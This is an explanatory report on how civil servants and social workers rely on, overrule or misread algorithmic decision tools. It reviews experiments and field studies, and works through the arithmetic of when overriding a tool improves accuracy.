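The practitioners who ignored a tool often misunderstood it. Some thought it could not take account of written case notes, though both machine-learning tools did. One objected that she could not be sure it was "100% accurate every time", though no social worker is either. Others had better reasons, because the rule-based tool ran on data that were often out of date. One practitioner reasonably came to distrust it after she went to a school to discuss a child it had flagged as high risk and learned that the child had died.

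A colleague who used the same tool knew about the old data, so she used the flags to decide which children to discuss first, then gave partner organisations two weeks' notice to bring current information. Snow found no apparent link between years of experience and how people used the tools, but 13 people are too few to rule one out.

The one person who deferred had said earlier in the interview that flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child whom the practitioner had met and had no concerns about, but for whom the tool had raised five flags. The practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects this reflected caution as much as deference, because an unnecessary visit does far less harm than missing a case of abuse. Closing a case because the score was low, despite being worried about the child, would be stronger evidence of deference, but nobody described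 doing that.

There are reasons to discount these accounts of behaviour. Two of the four sites had not yet started using their tool, so the practitioners there were predicting what they would do. The tools' designers arranged the interviews, and at least one practitioner said that managers had told staff not to base decisions solely on the tool, so practitioners may have given the answer they knew was approved. But Snow also cites an evaluation of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which reported that 39% of practitioners had not referred cases for further assessment when the tool required it. This suggests the reluctance is real.

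### How a tool that people mostly ignore can still do harm

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran between June and August 2023. The participants were 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, so it provides little direct evidence about civil servants. Unlike in the school-board experiments, however, the tasks had right answers.

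The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants, as if hiring or lending. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done many sums or returned a lot of money.

A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

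The professionals did not follow either AI very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They relied on the AIs too little, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either one. Those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

The European Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), states that people overseeing an AI are just as likely to follow it whether or not it is fair. This is accurate, but without the 55% figure, readers could easily picture people obeying a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul and colleagues explicitly report that they found aversion to algorithms and no automation bias.

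The generic AI, which was biased, changed whom professionals chose. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led professionals to discriminate against Italians. Their own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the AI's bias combined with theirs.

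A tool with little influence on officials can still matter a great deal if it always pushes decisions in the same direction. Suppose a tool changes five decisions in every hundred, each time to the disadvantage of the same group. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a year would get 500 of them wrong because of the tool, yet a supervisor watching any one caseworker would see someone who mostly ignored it. Establishing whether a tool is doing harm therefore requires comparing outcomes with and without it, not just asking whether officials defer to it.

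Deference may also grow with use. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that pilots and clinicians had long experience of automation that worked, whereas only 21% of the citizens who saw an algorithm's score in their 2020 experiments knew that public bodies used algorithms. Participants in the Dutch surveys made at most three decisions each, so they had little time to get used to a tool or bored of checking it. Some of the practitioners in Snow's study feared that colleagues would come to accept the output without question once the tools were established.

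### Clinics marked in red

In all these studies, people could compare the tool's output with other information, such as a written evaluation, a case file or knowledge of the streets. A policy official who reads a dashboard may have nothing to compare it with. An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, tested whether senior officials would act on a dashboard.

Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020), in *Data and Policy Decisions*, studied a programme for rural health clinics that ran from late 2011. Doctors were supposed to be at their clinics six days a week, but before the programme, surveyors who visited unannounced found them at only about a quarter of clinics. Inspectors were supposed to visit every month and mostly did not. The programme replaced the inspectors' paper forms with a smartphone app. The app recorded where and when each inspection took place and required a photograph of the inspector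 with all the staff present. The results went straight to a dashboard for senior health officials.

The researchers chose 18 of 35 districts at random to receive the programme. They then sent surveyors to 850 clinics in June and October 2012. In June, 51.9% of clinics in the districts with the app had received an inspection in the previous month, compared with 25.5% elsewhere. By October the figures were 33.8% and 23.5%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. More inspections did not clearly lead to better attendance. One method of analysis showed an increase in doctors' attendance and another did not, and no method showed an improvement among other staff.

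Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2018) reported in an earlier version of their paper that inspections rose by 74%, which averages the strong June result with the weak October one. They also wrote in the abstract that highlighting bad clinics raised doctors' attendance by 18.1 percentage points from 24.5%, but in the body of the paper those figures are for inspections. An official who read only the abstract would have come away with the wrong figure for attendance.

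The better-known result concerns the dashboard's highlighting, which turned an inspection report red if three or more of a clinic's seven staff were absent. (The introductions to both versions of the paper give the rule as "more than three", but the 2020 method section and results use three or more.) Callen and colleagues compared clinics with three absences, whose reports turned red, to clinics with two, whose reports did not. The two groups should otherwise be nearly alike, so a later difference in attendance would suggest that officials had reacted to the highlighting.

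When surveyors visited 11 to 25 days after an inspection, they found doctors present at 41.3% of the clinics that had turned red on the dashboard and 23.6% of those that had stayed uncoloured. Officials said they looked at the dashboard about once a week, so a delay of this length is plausible. Nobody recorded what the officials did next, but the researchers' contacts in government thought senior officials had most likely reprimanded the doctors.

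The estimate is based on only 130 inspection reports, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 34 percentage points. It is no longer statistically significant when the researchers add clinics with fewer than two absences or more than three. Clinics that had an unusually bad day might also have improved anyway. The researchers found no signs of this, but their checks were too weak to rule it out. The result is encouraging evidence that officials act on a dashboard, but it does not reliably show how much difference that makes.

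The effect also seemed to depend on politics. Turning red raised doctors' attendance by about 36 points in the most competitive third of constituencies but had no apparent effect in the least competitive third. Of the senior health officials, 44% said that a politician had interfered in the previous year when they tried to punish an employee. These comparisons are speculative because the samples are smaller still, but they suggest that officials may believe a dashboard and still be unable to act on it.

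If the result is right, the officials were relying on a cut-off that the researchers had chosen, and they did not know the formula. The researchers set it at three absences because most reports showed two or three, which gave them the most data for their experiment. They did not base it on how many staff a clinic needs. A clinic with two people missing was barely better off than one with three, but only the clinic with three was likely to get a telephone call.

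It was reasonable for the officials to act, because the staff were absent, the call took little effort, and somebody with dozens of clinics can sensibly start with a red row. Calling about a red row is quite different from ending a teacher's contract because of a score. But the rule counted every job equally, so a clinic without its doctor and dispenser stayed uncoloured, while one with its doctor present but three junior staff missing turned red. Callen and colleagues also note in the 2018 version that midwives, lady health workers and school health supervisors typically travel to see people. If an inspector recorded all three as absent, the clinic would have turned red even though everybody was at work.

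## What sector expertise adds when the tool is right and when it is wrong

An official who knows a sector can recognise some of a tool's mistakes, which is the usual argument for leaving the decision to her. But she will also sometimes overrule the tool when it is right. Whether her expertise improves decisions depends on how often she does each, and on how accurate the tool is.

### The arithmetic of overruling a tool

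Suppose a tool recommends yes or no in every case, and an official either follows the recommendation or overrules it. Her results depend on three numbers:

- a is the tool's accuracy, meaning the share of its outputs that are right.
- r is the share of right outputs that she follows.
- s is the share of wrong outputs that she overrules.

Joint accuracy = ar + (1 − a)s

When there are only two possible answers, an official who overrules a wrong output always reaches the right answer. The formula therefore adds the cases where she follows a right output to the cases where she corrects a wrong one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about used-car listings, calls r "correct adherence" and s "corrective override".

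A tool that is right 90% of the time gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and 100 wrong. If the official follows 95% of the right outputs, she turns 45 correct answers into mistakes, so she has to catch more than 45 of the tool's 100 mistakes to improve on it (s above 0.45). If the tool is right 98% of the time and she still follows 95% of its right outputs, she turns 49 correct answers into mistakes and has only 20 to catch, so she would make the results worse even if she caught them all.

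More generally, she improves on the tool only if:

s ÷ (1 − r) > a ÷ (1 − a)

The left side is how many times more likely she is to overrule a wrong output than a correct one. The right side is the odds that the tool is correct, which are 9 to 1 for a 90% accurate tool and 49 to 1 for a 98% accurate one. The table shows the share of correct outputs she can reject before she does more harm than good.

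| Tool's accuracy | Limit if she catches half the mistakes | Limit if she catches every mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 98% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

People can miss these limits by a wide margin. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a lie-detection experiment, participants saw the predictions of a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. According to the formula, they must have rejected between 16% and 27% of the model's correct answers, depending on how many of its mistakes they caught.

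As tools improve, officials need to overrule them less often and for better reasons. This is hard to learn, partly because a better tool makes fewer mistakes for them to learn from. But a tool's accuracy is an average over past cases, and it can fall suddenly. If a ministry changes the rules for a benefit in April, a tool trained on last year's claims may be wrong about many of this year's. An official who knows the benefit would expect these mistakes, and her ability to catch them would matter again.

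The formula also counts every mistake equally, which is often unreasonable. Suppose a tool is right about 98% of 1,000 reports of child abuse, and in all 20 of its mistakes it rated a child in danger as safe. A social worker catches ten of these mistakes but also orders 49 unnecessary visits. Joint accuracy falls from 98% to 94.1%, but her changes do more good than harm if missing a child in danger is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

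The formula also does not apply to questions with no right answer, such as how much flood safety should count compared with hospitals. It leaves out accountability too, because an official has to be able to give reasons for a decision as well as get it right.

### Thirty immigration cases

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experience helps people catch a tool's mistakes. Participants granted or refused asylum or a residence permit in 30 cases based on those of the Dutch immigration service. They had the relevant law in front of them, and every case had an undisputed answer.

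Participants made some decisions with no suggestion, some with a suggestion from a machine-learning system that also estimated how certain it was, and the rest with a suggestion from a set of explicit rules they could read. The researchers made half of the suggestions wrong, did not tell participants how often to expect errors, and gave no feedback during the session.

The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30. Each figure is an average of 30 results.

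| Participants | No tool | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |

Without a tool, experienced people made four more correct decisions than inexperienced people, and with a tool they made about three more. Experienced people with no tool did slightly better than inexperienced people with a tool that showed its rules. Both kinds of support helped both groups, and there was no sign that either group benefited more (p = 0.868 for the interaction between experience and type of support), though groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest difference. Janssen and colleagues write in their abstract that explanation "combined with experience" helps people detect wrong suggestions. The benefits of explanation and experience did add up, but the data give no reason to think that either made the other more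 effective.

Anyone who followed every suggestion would have scored 15, so all the groups did far better than the tool. Janssen and colleagues report only total scores, but the formula gives a minimum for s, the share of wrong suggestions that a group overruled. That minimum is 82% for the experienced group using the visible rules and 54% for the inexperienced group using machine learning.

A suggestion that is wrong half the time is about as useful as a coin toss, so it is odd that the tools helped at all. The benefit probably came from something else on the screen, such as the rules or the estimate of certainty, or from having a reason to look at the case twice. Officials would also stop using a tool if they knew it was wrong half the time. At that error rate, catching a mistake matters as much as accepting a correct answer, which favours sceptical people, but the same scepticism would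 do more harm with an accurate tool.

Janssen and colleagues could not recruit enough immigration officials for their experiment, so most participants were master's students preparing to work in government, with a few civil servants. Participants counted as "experienced" if they had applied for a Dutch residence permit, as the international students had. Having filled in the form is useful experience, but it is not the same as having decided a thousand applications. International students may also have differed from the other participants in ways unrelated to permits. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that familiarity with a subject helps, but weak evidence about how much a career in it would help.

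### Experts who ignore good advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) provides some evidence that experts overrule advice too much. The study compared 70 American national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public recruited online. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or people, and could revise their answers.

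The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

Weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 180 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 175 has moved 29% of the way to the advice, and so has given it a weight of 29%. People in such experiments typically give advice a weight of 30% to 35%, although they would usually be more accurate if they gave it 50%. The professionals gave it less than 30%, whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, and made more accurate forecasts than the professionals when the advice had that label. When it was labelled as coming from people, the two groups were about equally accurate.

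The experiment shows clearly that professionals take less advice, but how much accuracy they lose by doing so might differ with other events. It used only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It gave a 12% chance that sanctions would be imposed in response to a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and they were imposed on 29 December. Anyone who ignored the advice on that question was probably better off. The professionals were also not experts on another of the questions, how many cars Tesla would deliver.

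*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to be misled by wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people who had never tutored followed AI advice on teaching decisions more than experienced tutors did. They accepted more of the AI's mistakes but were still more accurate overall. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), expert quiz players wrongly ignored an AI on 3.9% of opportunities and wrongly followed it on 1.7%. Both figures are low, and the more skilled players were better at judging when to use the AI, so experts can learn to use such advice well.

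If expertise makes people both better at catching mistakes and more likely to reject correct answers, its value depends on the tool's accuracy. In an invented example, a specialist follows 90% of the tool's right outputs and overrules 70% of its wrong ones, while a generalist follows 98% and overrules 20%. If the tool is right 70% of the time, the specialist makes the correct decision in 84% of cases and the generalist in about 75%. If it is right 95% of the time, the figures are 89% for the specialist and 94% for the generalist. They do equally well when the tool is about 86% accurate. This shows how experts can do better with a tool in one experiment and novices in another.

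### Better than the person, worse than the tool

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

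People with an AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Both results can hold for the same official. If she would be right 70% of the time alone, and is right 85% of the time with a tool that is itself right 90% of the time, the tool raises her accuracy by 15 points, but she is still five points less accurate than the tool alone.

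The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The type of participant made no significant difference to whether the combination beat both.

One of the pooled studies used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for several tasks:

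| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and they reduced the AI's accuracy when they intervened. When identifying birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90% accuracy, assuming they chose between two answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

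Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents found and read the studies, and the October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The results were much the same, in that people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results tested the AI alone, but it stays negative when the researchers remove unusual experiments.

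The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. That suggests asking an official to handle the parts she knows best, such as judging whether local conditions have changed, rather than to give a second opinion on everything. The comparison is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Many of the tasks in both analyses were also very different from government work, and an official who uses one tool for years may learn more about it than someone who uses it for half an hour in a laboratory.

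### Information that the tool lacks

Expertise is most useful when it includes information that the tool does not have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) divides the benefit of AI advice into the value of the new information and a penalty for combining it badly. For example, a doctor may not realise that an AI's recommendation already reflects a test result, and count the result twice. An official could make the same mistake by raising a district's flood risk rating because of a flood five years ago that the index already includes.

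Two experiments in Senegal had opposite results, probably for this reason. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) varied how much property tax valuations in the capital relied on officials and how much on an algorithm, then compared the results with values from professional assessors. The algorithm was more accurate than the officials, and a fully rule-based method beat methods that combined the two. The researchers attribute the officials' errors to limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners.

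*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, compared two ways of choosing which taxpayers to audit. Tax inspectors chose half of one country's annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' and detected 47% less evasion. The inspectors presumably knew things about local businesses that were not in the tax records, though they may also have worked harder on the cases they had chosen.

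The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20, calculated from past records, that predicted the risk of removal from home. These children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the overall share of reports that the teams investigated did not change.

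The notes of the social workers' discussions suggest that the score, by summarising the family's history, freed them to consider what had changed since then, such as a new partner or a parent who had stopped drinking. The benefit did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores, and nearly all of it was in complicated cases. The score predicted how likely a child was to enter care, but the workers had to decide whether an investigation would help.

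Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the children with the highest scores. Under realistic assumptions, social workers with the tool did better than this rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract makes the stronger claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation. However, the researchers deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the algorithm, so the result still reflects well on the social workers.

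Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied another child-protection tool, which displayed some wrong scores because of a technical fault. The call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that this was true even when overruling the tool required a supervisor's approval. The workers could therefore tell good scores from bad ones to some extent, which is what a high s and a high r require.

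*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of the judges chose when to overrule it no better than at random. Somebody who overrules at random rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate, which lowers accuracy if the tool is right more than half the time. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. All the judges were experts by any ordinary definition, so a department that wants to know whose overrides help has to keep records of overrides and check the results.

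### Judging a model of the economy

In most of these studies, the tool gave advice about one case. Policy officials more often work with a forecast for a whole country. Daan Kolkman, a sociologist and data scientist, spent two and a half years with British and Dutch officials who used eight models, including one for pensions and one for the Dutch economy. In 38 interviews, he asked model developers and policy analysts how they decided whether to believe a model. He sorted their answers into four groups:

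- Intuitive checks compare a model's results with common sense, a newspaper article or another model.
- Formal checks use analysis, such as comparing past forecasts with what happened.
- Procedural checks keep a record of changes to the model and make sure that somebody has tested them.
- Evaluative checks bring in outsiders to review the model.

Most of the people Kolkman spoke to never ran the model themselves and relied on intuition. This is quick, and it works if the intuition is good. In one office, officials used a model to forecast how many property deeds they would have to process. It predicted more conveyance deeds, which transfer a property to a new owner, than mortgage deeds. One official had never seen this in his time there. He and his colleagues reasoned that every sale needed a mortgage, so they lowered the conveyance forecast to match the number of mortgages.

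The model's forecast was correct. Conveyances can exceed mortgages because some people buy a house without borrowing, and the officials had mistaken a long-standing pattern for a rule. A newcomer with no expectations about mortgages would probably have left the forecast alone. This is one anecdote, and Kolkman did not count how often such interventions helped. The officials were right to investigate, since an unusual result can also be a sign that something is broken, but they were wrong to change the forecast before they had found a problem with it.

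Another official compared forecasts of conveyances for 2005 to 2009 with the actual workload. The model had predicted too few while the economy was growing and too many after growth slowed in 2008. He needed only the old forecasts and a count of the deeds to find this, not a theory of the housing market. He now knew when the model tended to be wrong and in which direction, which was more useful than a general suspicion.

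Understanding how a model works internally is much harder. Some officials told Kolkman that they needed up to a year to learn to run one without help, even if they had used other models before. One who worked with a model's spreadsheets had "no idea" how its developers had arrived at the numbers in them. Experts on the same model also disagreed about what it was for. Analysts used the MARKAL model to estimate the cost of meeting Britain's climate targets, but at least one modeller in the same building thought this use was inappropriate.

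### Decisions that cross sectors

A generalist who compares proposals from ten sectors might know one of them well. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time in each. In her own sector, she follows 97% of the right outputs and catches 80% of the wrong ones, so her decisions are right about 95% of the time. In the other nine, she follows 95% and catches 20%, so her decisions are right 87.5% of the time. Her overall accuracy is about 88%, which is worse than the tool's. If she overruled the tool only in her own sector, her overall accuracy would be about 90.5%. Her expertise therefore helps only if she knows which decisions it covers. The officials who lowered the conveyance forecast thought that decision was well within their expertise.

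Even an accurate correction can make a comparison worse. Suppose a tool scores every proposal ten points too high, and gives a road and a flood scheme 70 each. An official who used to work on transport knows that traffic forecasts tend to be too high, so she lowers the road's score to 60, which is correct. She knows nothing about floods and leaves the other score at 70. The flood scheme now ranks higher, although the two are equally good. To compare them fairly, she would need someone to examine the flood scheme just as sceptically, or she would have to leave both scores alone until someone could.

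A department can bring in specialists, but not for every figure in every briefing, so it would help if knowledge of the tool could make up for some of the missing sector expertise. Knowledge of the tool would apply in every sector the tool covers, unlike knowledge of flood defence or hospital waiting times.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn when to trust a tool if they find out how its advice turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, the pair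 tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), although the true figure could plausibly be zero or slightly negative. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Officials rarely get feedback like this, because outcomes such as reoffending can take years to measure. A colleague in her department could collect the old forecasts and outcomes for her, as the official with the conveyance deeds did for himself.

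An official can know where a tool is weak without knowing the right answer. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for the four-fifths of cases with recent data and only 70% of the time for the fifth with old data. A generalist who knows this should still not reverse any of the tool's answers on that basis alone, because even those based on old data are more likely right than wrong. She can instead send the cases with old data to a specialist. If the specialist gets 90% of them right, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, and the specialist reviews only one case in five.

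The practitioner in Snow's study did something similar when she asked partner organisations for current information because she knew the flags were out of date. She also had sector expertise, but this step depended mainly on knowing how old the data were, which a tool could easily display next to the score.

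## Looking beneath the aggregate

An official who learns that a score is based on old data has already begun to examine what is behind it. Drill-down lets her go further, one level at a time. This takes time, and many errors are visible at only one level, so it helps to know what can be found at each.

### What an official can open

District A from the earlier example had an average score of 60, although its flood protection scored only 10. Suppose the ministry calculated the flood score from an assessment of every home.

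| Level | What the official opens | An error she might find |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The scores for health, transport and flood protection | Good hospitals and buses hide poor flood protection |
| Records | The assessments of individual homes | Somebody entered one street twice |
| Sources | Where each assessment came from, and its date | The flood map is older than the flood wall |
| Assumptions | The definitions, weights and formula | The index counts kilometres of wall instead of safe homes |

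An official can open the component scores in a few seconds and notice a 10 next to a 90 without knowing anything about floods. But the official can't tell from the components whether the 10 is itself wrong, and checking the records might not expose the error either. If every assessment accurately copies an out-of-date map, each one will look correct until somebody checks the map's date. An index can also have accurate records and recent sources and still measure the wrong thing.

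An official also cannot find missing records by reading the existing ones. If a council never assessed its caravan parks, there will be no records of those assessments to check. The official would have to compare the number of records with an outside total, such as the number of homes on the council tax list.

### How many records to read

Suppose a share p of the records is wrong, and the official picks n of them at random from a large set. The chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, she needs to read enough records that:

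(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

If 5% of the records are wrong, she needs to read 59, and if 1% are wrong, she needs to read 299. Dividing three by the error rate gives nearly the same answers (60 and 300) and is easy to do in a meeting.

A busy official is more likely to read ten records than a large sample. If 5% of all the records are wrong, she has only a 40% chance of seeing an error in those ten. If she finds no errors, she can be 95% confident only that the overall error rate is below about 26%.

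These figures assume that she recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only half, she will notice errors in about 2.5% of the records instead of 5%, and she has to read 119 records instead of 59. The table gives the number of records she has to read for a 95% chance of noticing at least one error.

| Share of records that are wrong | She recognises every error | She recognises half | She recognises one in five |
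|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 | 748 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |

At three minutes a record, an expert would need about three hours to detect a 5% error rate, and someone who recognises one error in five would need about 15 hours.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that she misses errors at random. A generalist who does not know that a map of river flooding leaves out flooding from blocked drains will accept every record with that fault, however many she reads. She may also suspect correct records. If one correct record in twenty looks wrong to her, and she recognises half of the real errors, she will flag about three correct records and one or two real errors in a sample of 59 with a 5% error rate. She would need a specialist to tell them apart, so access to the records cannot replace sector expertise.

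The sample must also be random, because the first 59 records in a file may all come from the same office. One error in 59 records shows that errors exist, but the true rate could be well under 1% or as high as about 9%.

### The 2050 Calculator

The 2050 Calculator let officials see and change its assumptions, whereas most tools only let officials see them. The UK's Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) launched it in 2010 to explore how the country could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 80% by 2050. Civil Service World's *The decline of DECC’s 2050 Calculator reflects the limitations of civil service* describes it as a solution to the limitations of a book that ministers and policymakers had found invaluable. The book set out what was physically possible, but its figures went out of date and it couldn't cover every scenario.

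The user chooses how hard the country pursues each of many options, such as building wind turbines, changing how people travel or turning down the heating. The top setting is the most that physical and practical constraints allow, according to the UK government's brochure. The tool then calculates the effects on the whole energy system. A user who rules out one option has to make up for it elsewhere, often in a sector she knows less well. One member of the public who refused to use nuclear power ended up relying on imported electricity and got only to 64%. Others discovered how much land biofuels need.

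Users can choose how much of the model to see. LEDS GP's *2050 Calculator UK* lists three versions: a simplified simulation (My2050), a more detailed web tool, and the full Excel model for experts. My2050 has 14 levers, each with a scale from 0 to 3. The simpler versions are easier to use, but they make some of the choices for the user. EnergyNumbers' *2050 Calculator* (2012), a post on a personal website, announced a revised version of the model that, among other changes, let users alter how much coal, oil and gas the UK extracts. DECC's spreadsheet already had this option but its web tool did not, so people who used only the web tool could not have known that the amount was adjustable.

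Civil Service Quarterly's *Opening up the energy debate* (2014) explains that the DECC team refused requests to publish an official "Government pathway" and instead reported themes that had emerged from using the calculator. One was that the UK might need to double its electricity use by 2050, which helped to inspire a reform of the electricity market. The calculator therefore influenced policy without recommending a single answer. National Grid and Friends of the Earth, which are unlikely to want the same energy policy, both used it to make their own plans. Open Policy Making's *Opening up the energy debate* (2014) adds that the Macpherson report, a review of government models, credited the calculator with setting "a new standard" in transparency.

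The best evidence about people using the calculator comes from *Evaluation and learning from the 2050 public engagement programme* (Comber and Sheikh, 2011), an assessment for DECC of three workshops in London, Cumbria and Nottingham. The participants were councillors, campaigners, businesspeople and other community leaders. Of those who filled in the questionnaire afterwards, 94% said the calculator had taught them something, though nobody tested whether what they had learned was correct. In the same questionnaire, 88% said it had helped them think more clearly and 62% said it was easy to use.

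Some participants, particularly in London, disputed the assumptions. One objected that the calculator let users increase flying but not reduce it. Others complained that it ignored changes in people's behaviour, although some of the levers already included them. The spreadsheet with the assumptions was online, but participants did not have it at the workshops, and Comber and Sheikh suspected that the spreadsheet might have confused them further. Participants relied on DECC's experts to explain what the settings meant. At Nottingham, which had only two experts, one participant complained that there were not enough. A generalist official using the calculator alone would have had access to the spreadsheet but would probably have had no expert to ask.

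An open model also needs regular updating. Nesta, an innovation charity, pointed out that the figures behind the calculator kept changing. Anyone who checks an assumption therefore needs to know when it was last updated. Despite this, over 30 countries use versions of the calculator, according to Imperial College London.

### Explanations and public registers

Drill-down is different from an explanation of a model's reasoning, such as a list of the features that raised a score, though the two are easy to confuse. An explanation is another output, usually produced by software that approximates what the model did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

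Even an accurate explanation of a score does not show what is in the records behind it. Suppose a tool gives a family a high risk score, and the explanation correctly attributes the score to five earlier reports. If three of those reports concern another family with the same surname, a social worker will discover this only by opening them.

Judging an explanation also requires expertise. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, point out that most people cannot assess an explanation of a government algorithm, and that the experts who provide one make disputable choices.

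Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found that explanations of an AI's answers can have opposite effects on whether people abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Their 200 participants judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000, and about half of them saw explanations. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were less likely to make this mistake, after adjusting for their other attitudes. But they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more of these mistakes. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the links between attitudes and mistakes may have other causes.

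Public registers offer even less ability to drill down, because they describe tools rather than particular outputs. The UK government publishes algorithmic transparency records, and Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. An official can learn from an entry what a tool is for and who built it, but not why district A scored 60.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the entries for all 409 systems in the Canadian register. The entries came from 42 organisations, although Canada's government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. They rarely described how staff learned to interpret the outputs, and many did not mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classification and summarising, where mistakes are inevitable. The study covered only the descriptions, so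 some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it. Still, an official who consulted the register to decide how far to trust an output would often find no guidance.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the American public estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants could see the model's formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the formula.

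For ordinary flats, people who saw a simple formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw a complex model as a black box. Most would have made better estimates by copying the model's predictions. The experiment also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because the formula added over a million dollars for the bathrooms and took no account of how few people could live there. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

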